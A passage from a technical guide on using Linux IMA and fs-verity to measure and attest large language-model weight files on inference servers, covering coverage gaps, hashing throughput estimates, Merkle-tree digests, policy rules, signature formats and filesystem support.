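The operator can download the weight shards to `/models` first and let vLLM load them from there. This uses local disk space and delays the start, since the server can't begin loading until the download finishes. Mounting the bucket through FUSE avoids the separate download but has the drawbacks described earlier. If neither option is acceptable, the server program itself has to hash the bytes as they arrive.

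Weights can also arrive after the server has started. SGLang's `update_weights_from_distributed` interface lets a training program send new arrays to the GPUs of a running server, and vLLM supports similar updates. Developers use this for reinforcement learning, where the weights change every few minutes. A server could load 30 genuine shards, leave 30 correct records and then replace all its weights this way without opening a file. SGLang's `update_weights_from_disk` does open files, so the policy can cover it. A production server that doesn't need these updates should keep the interfaces disabled or inaccessible.

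### Memory files and borrowed descriptors

The `memfd_create` system call creates an in-memory file with no path in any directory. A downloader can fill one with weights and hand it to the server, which maps it like a normal shard. Creating the file doesn't go through the open function, and the mapping isn't executable, so IMA adds no record to the list. A process that opens the file again through `/proc/self/fd` does trigger `FILE_CHECK`. The kernel treats the file as part of tmpfs, so on the example server the policy's tmpfs lines determine whether the open is measured. A read-only open by user 990 produces a record whose name starts with `memfd:`. Running a program from such a file triggers `BPRM_CHECK` as usual.

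A process can also receive a descriptor that another process has opened. With the `OpenFile=` setting, systemd opens a file as root and passes the descriptor to a service when the service starts. IMA checks the open against root's user ID and does not check again when the server receives the descriptor. A rule with `uid=990` therefore misses a shard that root opened on another disk, whereas the `fsuuid` rule covers every shard on `/models`, whoever opens it.

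No policy rule can make IMA measure a `memfd` when it is created. But if a verifier recognises the loader's digest in the records of the server's own code, it can find out whether that loader ever creates `memfd`s or accepts descriptors from other processes.

### Network filesystems

NFS and similar filesystems look like local disks to a loader, and the open triggers `FILE_CHECK` in the normal way. The kernel of the model server fetches the whole shard over the network to hash it. On the example server, the final `uid=990` line already covers these files. A rule for NFS alone can use its type number:

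```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsmagic=0x6969
```

When the kernel drops a page and fetches it again, the file server can return different data. A changed shard may also keep its old mark on the client, because IMA detects only local writers. vLLM's `eager` strategy, which its documentation recommends for network storage because mapped reads are slow there, helps a little with the first problem. It reads each file in full soon after opening it, so any pages still in the cache are the ones that the kernel hashed. If the shards are copied to a local disk before the inference server starts, the file server is no longer involved once the copy is complete, and the kernel hashes the copy that the inference server will use.

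## How long does hashing very large weight files take?

One processor core needs about a minute and a half to hash the example server's 140 GB of weights. If the kernel hashes eight shards at once from a fast local disk, it finishes in less than half a minute. Both figures come from a simple formula:

time ≈ file size / min(storage speed, hash speed of one core)

The time to hash a large weight file depends on the slower of the disk's read speed and the hash speed, because reading and hashing overlap. IMA reads a file one page at a time and passes each page to the hash function before it reads the next. Meanwhile, the kernel's read-ahead fetches the following part of the file from disk. If the whole file is already in the page cache, only the hash speed matters.

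A second core doesn't speed up the hashing of a single file, because SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks and each step needs the result of the previous one. *Optimize dm-verity and fsverity using multibuffer hashing* (Biggers, 2024) explains that, for the same reason, a single hash can't always keep even one core fully busy. Biggers later added code to the kernel's cryptographic library that computes two hashes at once on one core. *lib/crypto: x86/sha256* (Biggers) reports that this raises throughput by 38% on Intel's Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids servers and by 98% on AMD's Zen 4. The code needs two separate messages of equal length, such as the blocks that fs-verity hashes. An ordinary file hash is one long message, so it doesn't help IMA. The only way to use more cores is to open several shards at once.

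### The speed of one core

Most current server processors have instructions for SHA-256. The public benchmark collection bench.cr.yp.to's *amd64 rome0* gives 2.02 processor cycles per byte for long messages, and bench.cr.yp.to's *amd64 cezanne*, from a different AMD machine, gives the same figure. At an assumed clock speed of 3 GHz this is

3.0 billion cycles per second / 2.02 cycles per byte ≈ 1.5 GB/s

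At 4 GHz it would be about 2 GB/s. Some consumer chips are faster. CryptoHives' *macOS Arm64 Apple M4 Hash Benchmarks* lists 44.7 microseconds, or about 2.9 GB/s, for hashing 128 KB with SHA-224, which is SHA-256 with different starting values and a shorter output. A server core with a lower clock speed probably won't reach that speed.

These speeds depend on the kernel using the special instructions, and older kernels often don't. Biggers writes in *dm-verity* that people commonly forgot to enable the optimized SHA-256 code, and that Linux 6.16 enables it by default. On earlier kernels, IMA sets up its default hash function once, early in boot. If the distribution supplies the fast code as a module that loads later, IMA can keep using the plain C version until the next reboot. At an assumed 12 cycles per byte, the C version hashes 0.25 GB/s.

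### The example model, cold and warm

The table applies the formula to 30 shards of 4.7 GB each. "Warm" means all the shards are in the page cache, and "cold" means none are. The storage speeds and the 3 GHz clock are assumptions.

| Situation | One shard at a time | Eight at once |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, SHA-256 at 1.5 GB/s per core | 93 s | 12 s |
| Cold, local NVMe disk at 6 GB/s | 93 s | 23 s |
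| Cold, network disk at 1 GB/s | 140 s | 140 s |
| Warm, SHA-256 in plain C at 0.25 GB/s per core | 560 s | 75 s |

In the warm case, hashing 30 shards eight at a time takes four rounds of 3.1 seconds each, with two cores idle in the last round. Eight cores could hash 12 GB/s, but the NVMe disk supplies only half of that. With the network disk, the number of cores hardly affects the hashing time.

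A single 140 GB GGUF file always takes the time in the left column. So, usually, does a server whose eight workers open the shards in the same order. To get the times on the right, the operator can open the shards in parallel before the server starts:

```
printf '%s\n' /models/example-70b/*.safetensors |
  sudo -u '#990' xargs -P 8 -n 1 head -c 1 > /dev/null
```

A real disk may not deliver its advertised speed to a single reader. By default, Linux reads only about 128 KB ahead, which can be too little to keep a fast NVMe disk busy. It is easy to measure both speeds on an actual server, provided that no process is using the model and the filesystem is writable:

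```
f=/models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
sync; echo 3 | sudo tee /proc/sys/vm/drop_caches > /dev/null
time sudo -u '#990' head -c 1 "$f" > /dev/null
sudo touch "$f"
time sudo -u '#990' head -c 1 "$f" > /dev/null
```

The first `head` gives the cold time. It also fills the page cache, and `touch` makes the kernel hash the file again, so the second `head` gives the warm time. If the cold time is much longer, the disk is the bottleneck. A warm time of about three seconds matches the 1.5 GB/s above, while one near 19 seconds suggests the kernel is using the plain C code. For comparison, `openssl speed -evp sha256 -bytes 4096` measures the processor's SHA-256 speed outside the kernel.

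### Choosing the algorithm with ima_hash=

The boot option `ima_hash=` sets the default algorithm for file hashes, for example `ima_hash=sha256`. Without it, IMA uses the default that the distributor chose when building the kernel. The option doesn't affect template digests or files whose `security.ima` attribute names another algorithm. If the kernel doesn't recognise the name or can't set up the algorithm, it falls back to the built-in default. Checking the digest prefixes in the measurement list after a reboot shows which algorithm is in use.

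SHA-256 is nearly always the right choice for weights. Publishers and download sites commonly provide SHA-256 digests, which a verifier can use directly as reference values. SHA-1 takes 1.89 cycles per byte in the rome0 benchmark, so it would hash 140 GB about six seconds faster than SHA-256, but that doesn't justify using an algorithm with known collisions.

SHA-512 is slower than SHA-256 on most x86 servers because they have instructions only for SHA-256. Neither benchmark table above lists SHA-512 among the functions that take less than about 3.4 cycles per byte. At an assumed 5 cycles per byte, one core hashes 0.6 GB/s and the example model takes 233 seconds. SHA-512 is faster on older Intel servers without SHA-256 instructions, because it handles more data per step on a 64-bit processor. Many Arm servers have instructions for both.

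The kernel version also affects SHA-512 speed. *lib/crypto: x86/sha512* describes a long-standing problem in which the optimized x86 code was off by default. The fix was among the changes Biggers submitted for Linux 6.17. An operator who compared the two algorithms on an earlier kernel may therefore have measured SHA-512 without its optimized code.

Some hash functions are faster, such as BLAKE3, which takes 0.78 cycles per byte on the cezanne machine, partly because its tree structure lets a core work on several pieces of the input at once. Linux 6.18 doesn't offer BLAKE3 as an IMA algorithm.

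### How hashing affects the load that follows

Hashing leaves the weights in the page cache. If they are still there when the server reads them, they are read from disk only once, so the total time is less than the hash time plus the normal loading time. The next table assumes that the server opens all its shards one after another, then reads them, and that reading the cached data takes seven seconds (20 GB/s).

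| Storage | Memory | Without IMA | With IMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVMe, 6 GB/s | Holds all the weights | 23 s | 100 s |
| Network disk, 1 GB/s | Holds all the weights | 140 s | 147 s |
| NVMe, 6 GB/s | Holds few of them | 23 s | 117 s |
| Network disk, 1 GB/s | Holds few of them | 140 s | 280 s |

On a slow disk, measurement adds almost no loading time if there is plenty of memory, but doubles it if there is little, because the kernel has dropped most of the weights from memory before the server reads them. A loader that reads each shard immediately after opening it avoids this even when memory is short, since only one 4.7 GB shard has to stay in memory.

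A container's memory limit can cause the same problem on a large host. The kernel counts cached pages towards the limit of the container whose process read them, including pages the kernel read for hashing. A container limited to 64 GB can't keep 140 GB of weights in the cache, even if the host has 512 GB of memory. When the cache reaches the limit, the kernel discards old pages and doesn't kill the server, but the second read has to come from the disk.

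Hashing can also push data that other programs need out of memory. A host that serves one model directly from a memory-mapped file may slow down noticeably while the kernel hashes another model's weights.

### Start-up limits and health checks

A server can easily exceed a supervisor's default time limits while its workers wait for the kernel to hash the shards. Systemd gives a service 90 seconds to report that it is ready, slightly less than the 93 seconds it takes to hash the example model. With default settings, Kubernetes restarts a container after three consecutive failed liveness checks, made ten seconds apart.

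How much hashing remains after a restart depends on how the publisher split the weights. When a supervisor kills a worker in the middle of a hash, the kernel discards the partial result, but finished shards stay marked as measured. If the example server starts opening shards immediately and systemd kills it after 90 seconds, 28 of the 30 are finished, and the second attempt needs only six more seconds of hashing. If the weights were in a single GGUF file, the kernel would start again from the first byte at each attempt and never finish. Hashing also never finishes if the weights are in the server's container image, each restart creates a new overlay, and the time limit is shorter than the total hash time.

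The operator can raise the time limit, or hash the weights in a separate step before the server starts. A systemd `oneshot` unit suits this step because it has no start-up time limit by default. It can run the parallel command above, and the server's unit can start once it finishes. On Kubernetes, a startup probe with a generous time limit delays the liveness probe until the server is ready.

### The cost of a TPM extend

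For each new record, the kernel also waits for the TPM to extend its register, which takes as long for a 4.7 GB shard as for a one-line configuration file. This time varies widely between physical and virtual TPMs, so this estimate uses an assumed 10 milliseconds per record. The 40 files of the example model would then add only 0.4 seconds to the 93 seconds of hashing.

A server that imports PyTorch and a large serving library may open several thousand Python module files. If 5,000 of them are new to the measurement list, measuring them takes 50 seconds at 10 milliseconds each, even though they contain very little data. Extra workers don't help because IMA adds records one at a time under a single lock for the whole machine. The delay mostly disappears after the first start, since IMA doesn't extend the register again for a record it already has.

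An administrator can estimate the latency with register 16, which the TPM standard sets aside for debugging:

```
time for i in $(seq 20); do
  sudo tpm2_pcrextend 16:sha256=$(printf '%064d' 0)
done
```

Dividing the result by 20 gives an upper limit, because it includes the time to start the tool.

### Why Linux 7.1 removed asynchronous hashing

Until Linux 7.0, an administrator could try to speed up IMA with separate cryptographic hardware. The boot option `ima.ahash_minsize=` set a minimum file size, at or above which IMA used the kernel's asynchronous hash interface. This interface can pass data to such hardware and let the processor do other work until the result arrives. Weight files would seem well suited to it because they are so large.

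*ima: remove buggy support for asynchronous hashes* (Biggers, 2026) removed IMA's support for asynchronous hashing in Linux 7.1. The first reason was that sending data to a separate engine and back is slow compared with using the instructions built into modern processors. The *dm-verity* patch gives the same reason for removing asynchronous hashing from another part of the kernel, but its evidence comes from encryption, and Biggers only expects similar results for hashing.

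For encrypting 4,096-byte messages on an Intel Emerald Rapids server, *fscrypt*, a related kernel patch, lists 16,171 MB/s for the processor and 289 MB/s for Intel's QuickAssist engine. Plain C code on the same processor reached 305 MB/s. The processor's advantage over QuickAssist must be smaller for SHA-256, because a core hashes far more slowly than it encrypts. Larger messages would also reduce the overhead per request. However, IMA's asynchronous code used 4 KB buffers unless the administrator set a larger size, so the test resembles its default behavior.

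The second reason was a set of bugs that Biggers found in a quick review:

- Several threads that set up the hash function at the same time could make the kernel use memory it had already freed.
- If IMA had only one buffer and a read failed, the kernel waited twice for the same event and never continued.
- Some data was in a kind of memory that the interface couldn't handle, so the kernel could crash or hash the wrong bytes.
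- Two functions stored 64-bit lengths in types that can be too small, which could cut off the upper part of the number.

The first two are plausible on a model server, where eight workers may open their files together and a disk may have a bad block. The truncated lengths probably did not affect a shard's digest, even though a 4.7 GB shard is longer than a 32-bit number can express. On a 64-bit kernel, the type in the function that allocates file buffers is large enough, and the other function hashes data already in memory.

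Biggers thought few people used the option. Anyone who did can delete it from the boot command line after upgrading to 7.1. The digests don't change, because both interfaces compute the same function.

### Can a GPU hash the weights?

A model server's GPUs are natural candidates for hashing because they have far more memory bandwidth than its CPUs. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes a design from Intel Labs that runs SHA-256 and SHA-384 on Intel GPUs and connects the result to PyTorch and to a tool that records a model's history. For a large model, the design splits the file into chunks, hashes each one and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which every upper node is a hash of the nodes below it. The GPU can hash many chunks at once because they are independent.

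The paper estimates, without reporting timings, that a processor can need several minutes to hash a 100 GB model and 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. The second estimate implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s, which agrees well with the benchmarks above. At that speed, 100 GB would take only 36 to 72 seconds, so the "several minutes" must include delays from a slow disk or slow software.

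The paper's GPU estimates are harder to accept. The paper gives a latency of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1,000 GB/s, but only 32 GB/s for the PCIe 5.0 connection between CPU memory and the GPU. Moving the example model across that connection takes over four seconds, so the higher speed could apply only to weights already on the GPU.

IMA would have to change what it records to adopt this method, because the root of a Merkle tree isn't the file's SHA-256 digest and wouldn't match a publisher's ordinary checksum. A GPU could compute ordinary digests for 30 shards in parallel, but that would leave most of the GPU idle. IMA also has to finish hashing before the call to open the file returns, which may be before any program has set up the GPU. Only the tree carries over, and fs-verity already uses one on the CPU.

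The design also aims to close the gap between checking and use by hashing the weights on the device that will use them. The published PyTorch example doesn't achieve this because it reads the file once to hash it and then calls `torch.load` with the same path, which reads the file again.

### PAL*M's measurements in a confidential virtual machine

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) timed the hashing of real models in *PAL\*M*, a system that produces signed evidence about how someone trained, tested or used a model. It runs in a virtual machine that Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate from the host, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The virtual machine had 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory on an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y. A Python program computed the SHA-256 hashes, and the reported times are averages of five runs.

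To produce evidence about a single answer, PAL*M hashes the model, tokenizer, question and answer. The model makes up nearly all of the bytes hashed.

| Model | Size | Hashing | Whole task without PAL*M | Whole task with PAL*M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 GB | 27.2 s | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 GB | 16.3 s | 22.1 s | 40.6 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 7.15 GB | 14.6 s | 13.4 s | 29.9 s |

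These times correspond to roughly 0.5 GB/s, a third of the speed assumed for the example server. At Llama's rate, hashing 140 GB would take over four minutes. This rate is a poor forecast for IMA, because other results in the same paper are much faster. In a test of Llama on multiple-choice questions, hashing took 10.1 seconds, or about 1.5 GB/s. Hashing a 5.5 GB text dataset already in memory took 3.1 seconds, or 1.8 GB/s. The processor can evidently hash at these higher speeds, so the slower runs probably spent much of their time moving the weights to the hash function, perhaps by copying them back from the GPU. IMA reads files directly in the kernel, without copying them from a GPU.

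PAL*M's percentages don't apply to IMA either. Hashing and attestation take about two thirds of the time for one answer from Llama, but only 11% for a session of 50 questions, because PAL*M hashes the model once per session. One IMA measurement may cover weeks of requests and several restarts, so the hashing time is spread over far more requests. PAL*M's attestation time of about one second covers signed statements from TDX and the GPU, so it can't be used to estimate how long a TPM extend takes.

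One of the system's methods addresses a weakness IMA has with mapped files. When a dataset is too large for protected memory, PAL*M hashes each record as the program reads it, so the host can't substitute other data after the check. It combines these hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. Processing each record takes 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, mainly for arithmetic with 2,048-bit numbers. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the method could also cover mapped weights, but the weights would have to be hashed in large pieces. Processing the example model's roughly 34 million pages of 4,096 bytes one at a time, at 2.4 milliseconds each, would take almost 23 hours on one core.

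## How does fs-verity avoid hashing the whole file at open?

With fs-verity, the kernel hashes a weight file once, when the operator installs it, and stores the hashes of its blocks on disk. At each later open, IMA can take a digest from the filesystem instead of hashing the whole file, which is as quick for a 140 GB file as for a small one. The kernel checks each block against the stored hashes when it reads the block from disk. fs-verity is a filesystem feature and works without IMA. Biggers (2019), in *[GIT PULL] fs-verity for 5.4*, submitted it for Linux 5.4, and IMA rules have been able to record its digests since Linux 5.19.

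### The hash tree of one shard

The Linux kernel documentation page *fs-verity* describes how the kernel calculates a file's root hash. The kernel divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs the digests into blocks of the same size (4,096 bytes hold 128 SHA-256 digests), hashes those blocks, and repeats until only one block is left. The hash of that block is the root hash. If the last block of a level isn't full, the kernel fills it with zeros.

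For a shard of exactly 4.7 billion bytes, this gives three levels of hashes above the data:

| Level | Digests in it | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | none | 1,147,461 |
| 1 | 1,147,461 | 8,965 |
| 2 | 8,965 | 71 |
| 3 | 71 | 1 |

The tree has 9,037 blocks, or 37 MB, which is 0.79% of the shard's size. The trees of all 30 shards take up 1.1 GB. Three levels can cover a file of up to about 8.6 GB, so a single 140 GB GGUF file needs four levels.

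Suppose the server reads the byte at position 1,000,000,000. It is in data block 244,140, counting from zero. To check that block, the kernel makes four comparisons:

1. The hash of the data block must equal entry 44 in block 1,907 of level 1.
2. The hash of that level 1 block must equal entry 115 in block 14 of level 2.
3. The hash of that level 2 block must equal entry 14 in the top block.
4. The hash of the top block must equal the root hash, which the kernel holds in memory.

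The kernel hashes 16 KB to check this one block, whereas an ordinary file hash would cover all 4.7 GB. It also records which hash blocks it has already checked, and stops moving up the tree when it reaches one of them. Each level 1 block covers 512 KiB of data, so when a program reads a file from start to finish, the kernel needs a new level 1 block only once every 128 data blocks.

The filesystem has to store the Merkle tree on disk for this to work. If it stored only the root hash, the kernel would need to rebuild the tree from the whole file before it could check any of the data.

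### The descriptor and its digest

The root hash doesn't identify a file uniquely. The top block of the shard's tree holds 71 digests followed by zeros. Someone could save those 4,096 bytes as a separate file. That file fits into one block, so its root hash is the hash of that block, which is also the root hash of the 4.7 GB shard.

fs-verity therefore puts the root hash into a 256-byte structure, the descriptor, together with the file's size and the settings of the tree. The fs-verity digest is the hash of this descriptor:

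fs-verity digest = H(version || algorithm || block size || salt size || file size || root hash || salt || zeros)

The salt is an optional value of up to 32 bytes that the kernel puts in front of every block before hashing it. Most files have no salt. Because the descriptor includes the file size, the 4,096-byte file above and the shard have different digests.

### From the open to the last read

When a process opens the shard, the filesystem loads the descriptor before IMA runs. Zohar, in *[PATCH v7 0/5] ima*, notes that the kernel calls `vfs_open` immediately before `ima_file_check`, so the digest is in memory when IMA applies a `FILE_CHECK` rule. IMA copies the digest into the record and extends the register without reading any weights.

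This also closes the gap, described earlier, in which a hostile host returns the genuine shard during hashing and an altered block later. If the host alters a data block after the open, the block's hash no longer matches level 1. The host can recalculate the hashes up the tree, but then the top block doesn't match the root hash in the kernel's memory. If the host also replaces the descriptor before the open, everything matches, but the measurement list gets a digest that the verifier doesn't recognize. The root hash stays in memory as long as a process has the file open or mapped. If the kernel drops the inode, it also drops IMA's cache entry and measures the file again at the next open.

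A program never receives a block that fails the check. A `read` call returns an input/output error, and access through a mapping raises the signal `SIGBUS`, which normally kills the process. A llama.cpp server with a bad disk block in its mapped GGUF file would therefore crash, whereas without fs-verity it might compute with wrong weights. The kernel doesn't check a page again while it stays in the page cache, so fs-verity doesn't protect against changes in memory.

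Once fs-verity is enabled on a file, not even root can open it for writing or truncate it. Attempts fail with "Operation not permitted". This prevents both kinds of violation record for the shard, but it also breaks loaders that open weights in read-write mode. Root can still delete, rename or replace the file, or change its owner.

### Where the hashing time goes

fs-verity moves the work of hashing to other moments. The table uses the example server's 140 GB and the earlier assumption of 1.5 GB/s per core.

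| When | Ordinary file hash | fs-verity |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at installation | Nothing | 93 s, or 12 to 23 s with eight shards at once |
| First open after a boot or unmount | 93 s, or 12 to 23 s with eight shards at once | About 0.3 s for 30 shards, mostly for the TPM |
| Each read from disk | Nothing | About 0.7 s of one core's time per GB |

The tree stays on disk across reboots, so the step in the first row happens only once for each copy of the model. The kernel loses an ordinary file hash whenever it drops the inode.

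One load with fs-verity takes slightly more hashing than with a file hash, because the kernel also hashes the tree. But the kernel can spread the work over several cores, since the blocks don't depend on each other. Four cores hashing at 1.5 GB/s each can keep up with a disk that delivers 6 GB/s. In the best case, the example server loads from a cold NVMe disk in about 23 seconds, compared with the 100 seconds calculated earlier for file hashes taken one after another. The kernel code that computes two hashes at once also speeds up fs-verity.

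Linux kernel documentation calls sequential read performance excellent and notes that random reads are slower, but gives no figures. An administrator can measure the difference with a copy of a shard, because a copy doesn't inherit the tree:

```
cd /models/example-70b
sudo cp model-00001-of-00030.safetensors /models/plain.bin; sync
for f in model-00001-of-00030.safetensors /models/plain.bin; do
  sudo head -c 1 "$f" > /dev/null
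  echo 1 | sudo tee /proc/sys/vm/drop_caches > /dev/null
  time sudo cat "$f" > /dev/null
done
```

The `head` command makes IMA measure the file before the timed read. Writing `1` to `drop_caches` then drops the cached data but leaves the inodes and IMA's cache entries in memory, so the time for `cat` covers only the reading.

The kernel checks a page again each time it rereads it from disk. On the machine from the earlier example, with 64 GB of memory and a mapped 140 GB file, every pass through the weights reads at least 76 GB from disk. Checking that data takes about 50 seconds of processor time per pass, on a server that is already very slow. When the weights are copied to the GPUs once and stay there, the checking happens only during loading.

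Files protected by fs-verity don't support direct I/O because it would bypass the checks. If a loader opens a shard with `O_DIRECT`, the kernel falls back to ordinary reads through the page cache. GPUDirect Storage depends on direct transfers, so an operator has to choose between it and fs-verity.

### The rule and the record

Zohar (2022) added the option `digest_type=verity`, which replaces the file hash in a record with the fs-verity digest. IMA documentation gives this example:

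```
measure func=FILE_CHECK digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2
```

The template `ima-ngv2` differs from the default `ima-ng` in one detail. It puts the type of digest in front of the algorithm's name, as `verity` for an fs-verity digest and `ima` for an ordinary file hash (these digests are again invented):

```
10 2e6b…a1f8 ima-ngv2 verity:sha256:b7d3…40ce /models/example-70b/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
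10 c81d…573e ima-ngv2 ima:sha256:5c90…d3e4 /models/example-70b/tokenizer.json
```

If a rule has `digest_type=verity` but its template lacks this field, whose internal name is `d-ngv2`, the kernel accepts the rule and logs a notice that "verity rules should include d-ngv2". With the `ima-ng` template, the first record would show only `sha256:b7d3…40ce`, and a verifier couldn't tell which kind of digest it was.

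An intruder could make a small file pass for the shard in an `ima-ng` log. The shard's fs-verity digest, `b7d3…40ce`, is the ordinary SHA-256 hash of a 256-byte descriptor that anyone with the shard can compute. A file containing only those 256 bytes therefore has `b7d3…40ce` as its ordinary hash. If the intruder puts this file at the shard's path and an ordinary measure rule covers it, the kernel adds a record identical to the genuine shard's, including the template digest. Under `ima-ngv2`, the small file's record is labeled `ima` and the shard's is labeled `verity`. The template digest covers this label, so nobody can change it later without breaking the replay. A verifier should keep its reference values for the two types in separate lists.

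The record uses the same hash algorithm as the file's tree, whatever `ima_hash=` specifies. According to a July 2025 commit in the Linux kernel, fs-verity supports only SHA-256 and SHA-512.

### Files without an fs-verity digest

A measure rule with `digest_type=verity` can leave a file without fs-verity out of the measurement list. The 2022 version of the patch recorded such a file with an all-zero digest. A later fix by Matt Bobrowski, *ima: fix error handling logic when file measurement failed*, ended this and carries a request for inclusion in stable kernels from 5.19 on. A comment in Zohar's *ima_api.c* still describes the all-zero digest, but the code below it, from about Linux 6.12, returns an error and writes `no-verity-digest` to the audit log. In the October 2025 source by Sailer and colleagues, `process_measurement` skips adding the record after this error. The open then succeeds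 unless an appraise rule also applies.

A process can read a file that matches a verity rule without adding an entry to the measurement list. IMA stops at the first measure rule that matches, so a later rule won't record the file. No policy condition tests whether a file has fs-verity. If someone replaced the example server's `fsuuid` rule with a single verity rule, the kernel would stop recording the tokenizer, the chat template and any unannounced adapter.

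Enabling fs-verity on all 40 files would bring back the tokenizer and the chat template, but a new adapter would still be missing. It is safer to mark the files that have fs-verity and leave an ordinary rule for everything else. File groups work well for this. If group 991 owns the shards, these two lines take the place of the `fsuuid` line in the worked policy:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6 fgroup=991 digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2
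measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6 template=ima-ngv2
```

The narrower rule has to come first. The small files, and any adapter that someone adds under another group, match only the second rule and get an ordinary hash. An SELinux label or a separate filesystem for the large files would work in place of the group.

Root, or a member of group 991 who owns a file on that disk, can assign the group to an adapter that lacks fs-verity, and the kernel will not record the adapter. For the same reason, the model directory shouldn't have the setgid bit, which makes new files inherit the directory's group. An appraise rule for group 991 closes this gap by making the kernel refuse a file that has no fs-verity digest. The rule requires a signature on each shard, in the format described below.

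### Installing the shards in the right order

On ext4, the filesystem needs the `verity` feature, which an administrator can add to an existing filesystem with `tune2fs -O verity`. Older kernels can then mount it only read-only. The `fsverity` tool comes from the fsverity-utils package. After the download has finished, the operator runs:

```
cd /models/.incoming/example-70b
sudo chgrp 991 *.safetensors
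printf '%s\n' *.safetensors | sudo xargs -P 8 -n 1 fsverity enable
sudo fsverity measure *.safetensors
```

The third command builds the trees, eight at a time, using SHA-256 and 4,096-byte blocks by default. It fails if another process has the file open for writing or if the filesystem is read-only, so it must run before the `remount,ro` command from the earlier procedure. Killing it partway leaves the file unchanged. The last command prints each shard's digest and reports an error for any shard without one. The deployment script should stop on such an error, because otherwise the server could load that shard without a record.

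The `chgrp` command comes before `fsverity enable` because `fsverity enable` opens the shard for reading. If the shard still matched the ordinary rule at that open, the kernel would hash all of it, record the file hash and mark the file as measured in the integrity cache. In the source by Sailer and colleagues, the mark is per register, not per digest type, so later opens under the verity rule would record nothing. Running `sha256sum` before `chgrp` has the same effect.

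The cache can also cause trouble in the other direction, because once a verity rule has matched a file, the file's cache entry keeps the requirement for an fs-verity digest. If an operator then changes the file's group so that it is hashed normally, the kernel may still look for the digest and record nothing. Unmounting the filesystem discards the cache entries and solves both problems, so it is worth doing after any switch between the two kinds of rule.

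Container images need a separate test because IMA will probably find no digest for overlay files under a verity rule, and so add no record. In *ima_api.c*, IMA looks for the digest in the inode that the process opened. For a file in an image, that is the overlayfs inode, but the hash tree belongs to the backing file underneath. The backing filesystem still checks each block, even without a record. Weights on a bind mount from ext4 don't have this problem.

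### Signature version 3

A publisher or operator can also sign a shard's digest and store the signature in the file's `security.ima` attribute. With the template `ima-sigv3`, the record contains this signature as well as the digest and its type:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6 fgroup=991 digest_type=verity template=ima-sigv3
```

A verifier with the signer's public key can then accept files it has no reference value for. The measure rule itself doesn't check the signature.

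The older format, version 2, signs the file's digest directly. For fs-verity this would cause the same confusion as a record without a type, since a signature for the shard would also be valid for the 256-byte file that contains its descriptor. Version 3 therefore signs a small structure named `ima_file_id`:

signature = Sign(H(type of digest || hash algorithm || digest))

A sigv3 signature over an fs-verity digest is not valid for a file whose ordinary hash has the same value. The Linux kernel commit that introduced the format in May 2022 restricted it to fs-verity, and an appraise rule had to contain both `digest_type=verity` and `appraise_type=sigv3`.

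Zohar's changes for Linux 7.1 extended version 3 to ordinary file hashes. On 7.1 and later, `appraise_type=imasig` accepts either version, while `appraise_type=sigv3` requires version 3, with or without fs-verity. The example model's small files can therefore have the same kind of signature as its shards. A bug in the first version of this change kept the kernel from reading the hash algorithm from a version 3 signature on an ordinary file. If the signer had used SHA-512 and the machine's default was SHA-256, the kernel would compute the wrong kind of hash. Zohar (2026), in *[GIT PULL] integrity*, included Kamlesh Kumar's fix in the changes submitted for Linux 7.2.

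The same request adds signatures with ML-DSA, an algorithm that should withstand quantum computers. A large enough one could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that IMA has used so far. ML-DSA works only with version 3, where the signed data is always a short, fixed structure. The kernel hashes the file, or takes its fs-verity digest, as before.

ML-DSA-87, the strongest of the three standard ML-DSA variants, produces 4,627-byte signatures, but ext4 normally has room for only about 4,096 bytes of extended attributes outside the inode. An operator who wants to use ML-DSA-87 needs ext4's `ea_inode` feature or another filesystem. Signatures from the two smaller variants, at 2,420 and 3,309 bytes, fit.

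fs-verity also has built-in signatures of its own, which IMA doesn't need. Linux kernel documentation advises great care with them. One reason is that they don't make the kernel insist that a file has fs-verity in the first place.

### Which filesystems support it

| Filesystem | Support | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| ext4 | Linux 5.4 and later | `verity` feature, when formatting or with `tune2fs` |
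| f2fs | Linux 5.4 and later | `verity` feature, when formatting |
| btrfs | Linux 5.15 and later | None |
| XFS | In development in mid-2026 | |

The kernel also needs the build option `CONFIG_FS_VERITY`. NFS and FUSE aren't on the documentation's list of supported filesystems, so weights on network storage have to be copied to a local disk first.

XFS has no entry, which affects many servers because it is the default filesystem on Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Albershteyn (2026) posted the tenth version of a patch series, *fs-verity support for XFS with post EOF merkle tree*, on 20 May. The patches store the Merkle tree after the end of the file's data, as ext4 does. Brauner (2026), in *[GIT PULL 13/16 for v7.2] vfs iomap*, submitted shared code that XFS needs for this, but that code alone doesn't add fs-verity to XFS. To check for support on a newer kernel, an administrator can run `fsverity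 enable` on a test file. The command fails with "Inappropriate ioctl for device" if the filesystem doesn't support fs-verity.

### Digests that no publisher posts

Nobody can convert the SHA-256 file hashes that model publishers post into fs-verity digests without the files. The verifier, or someone it trusts, has to download the model, compare it with the published hashes and then calculate the fs-verity digests. `fsverity digest` does this in user space on any filesystem:

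```
fsverity digest --hash-alg=sha256 --block-size=4096 model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
```

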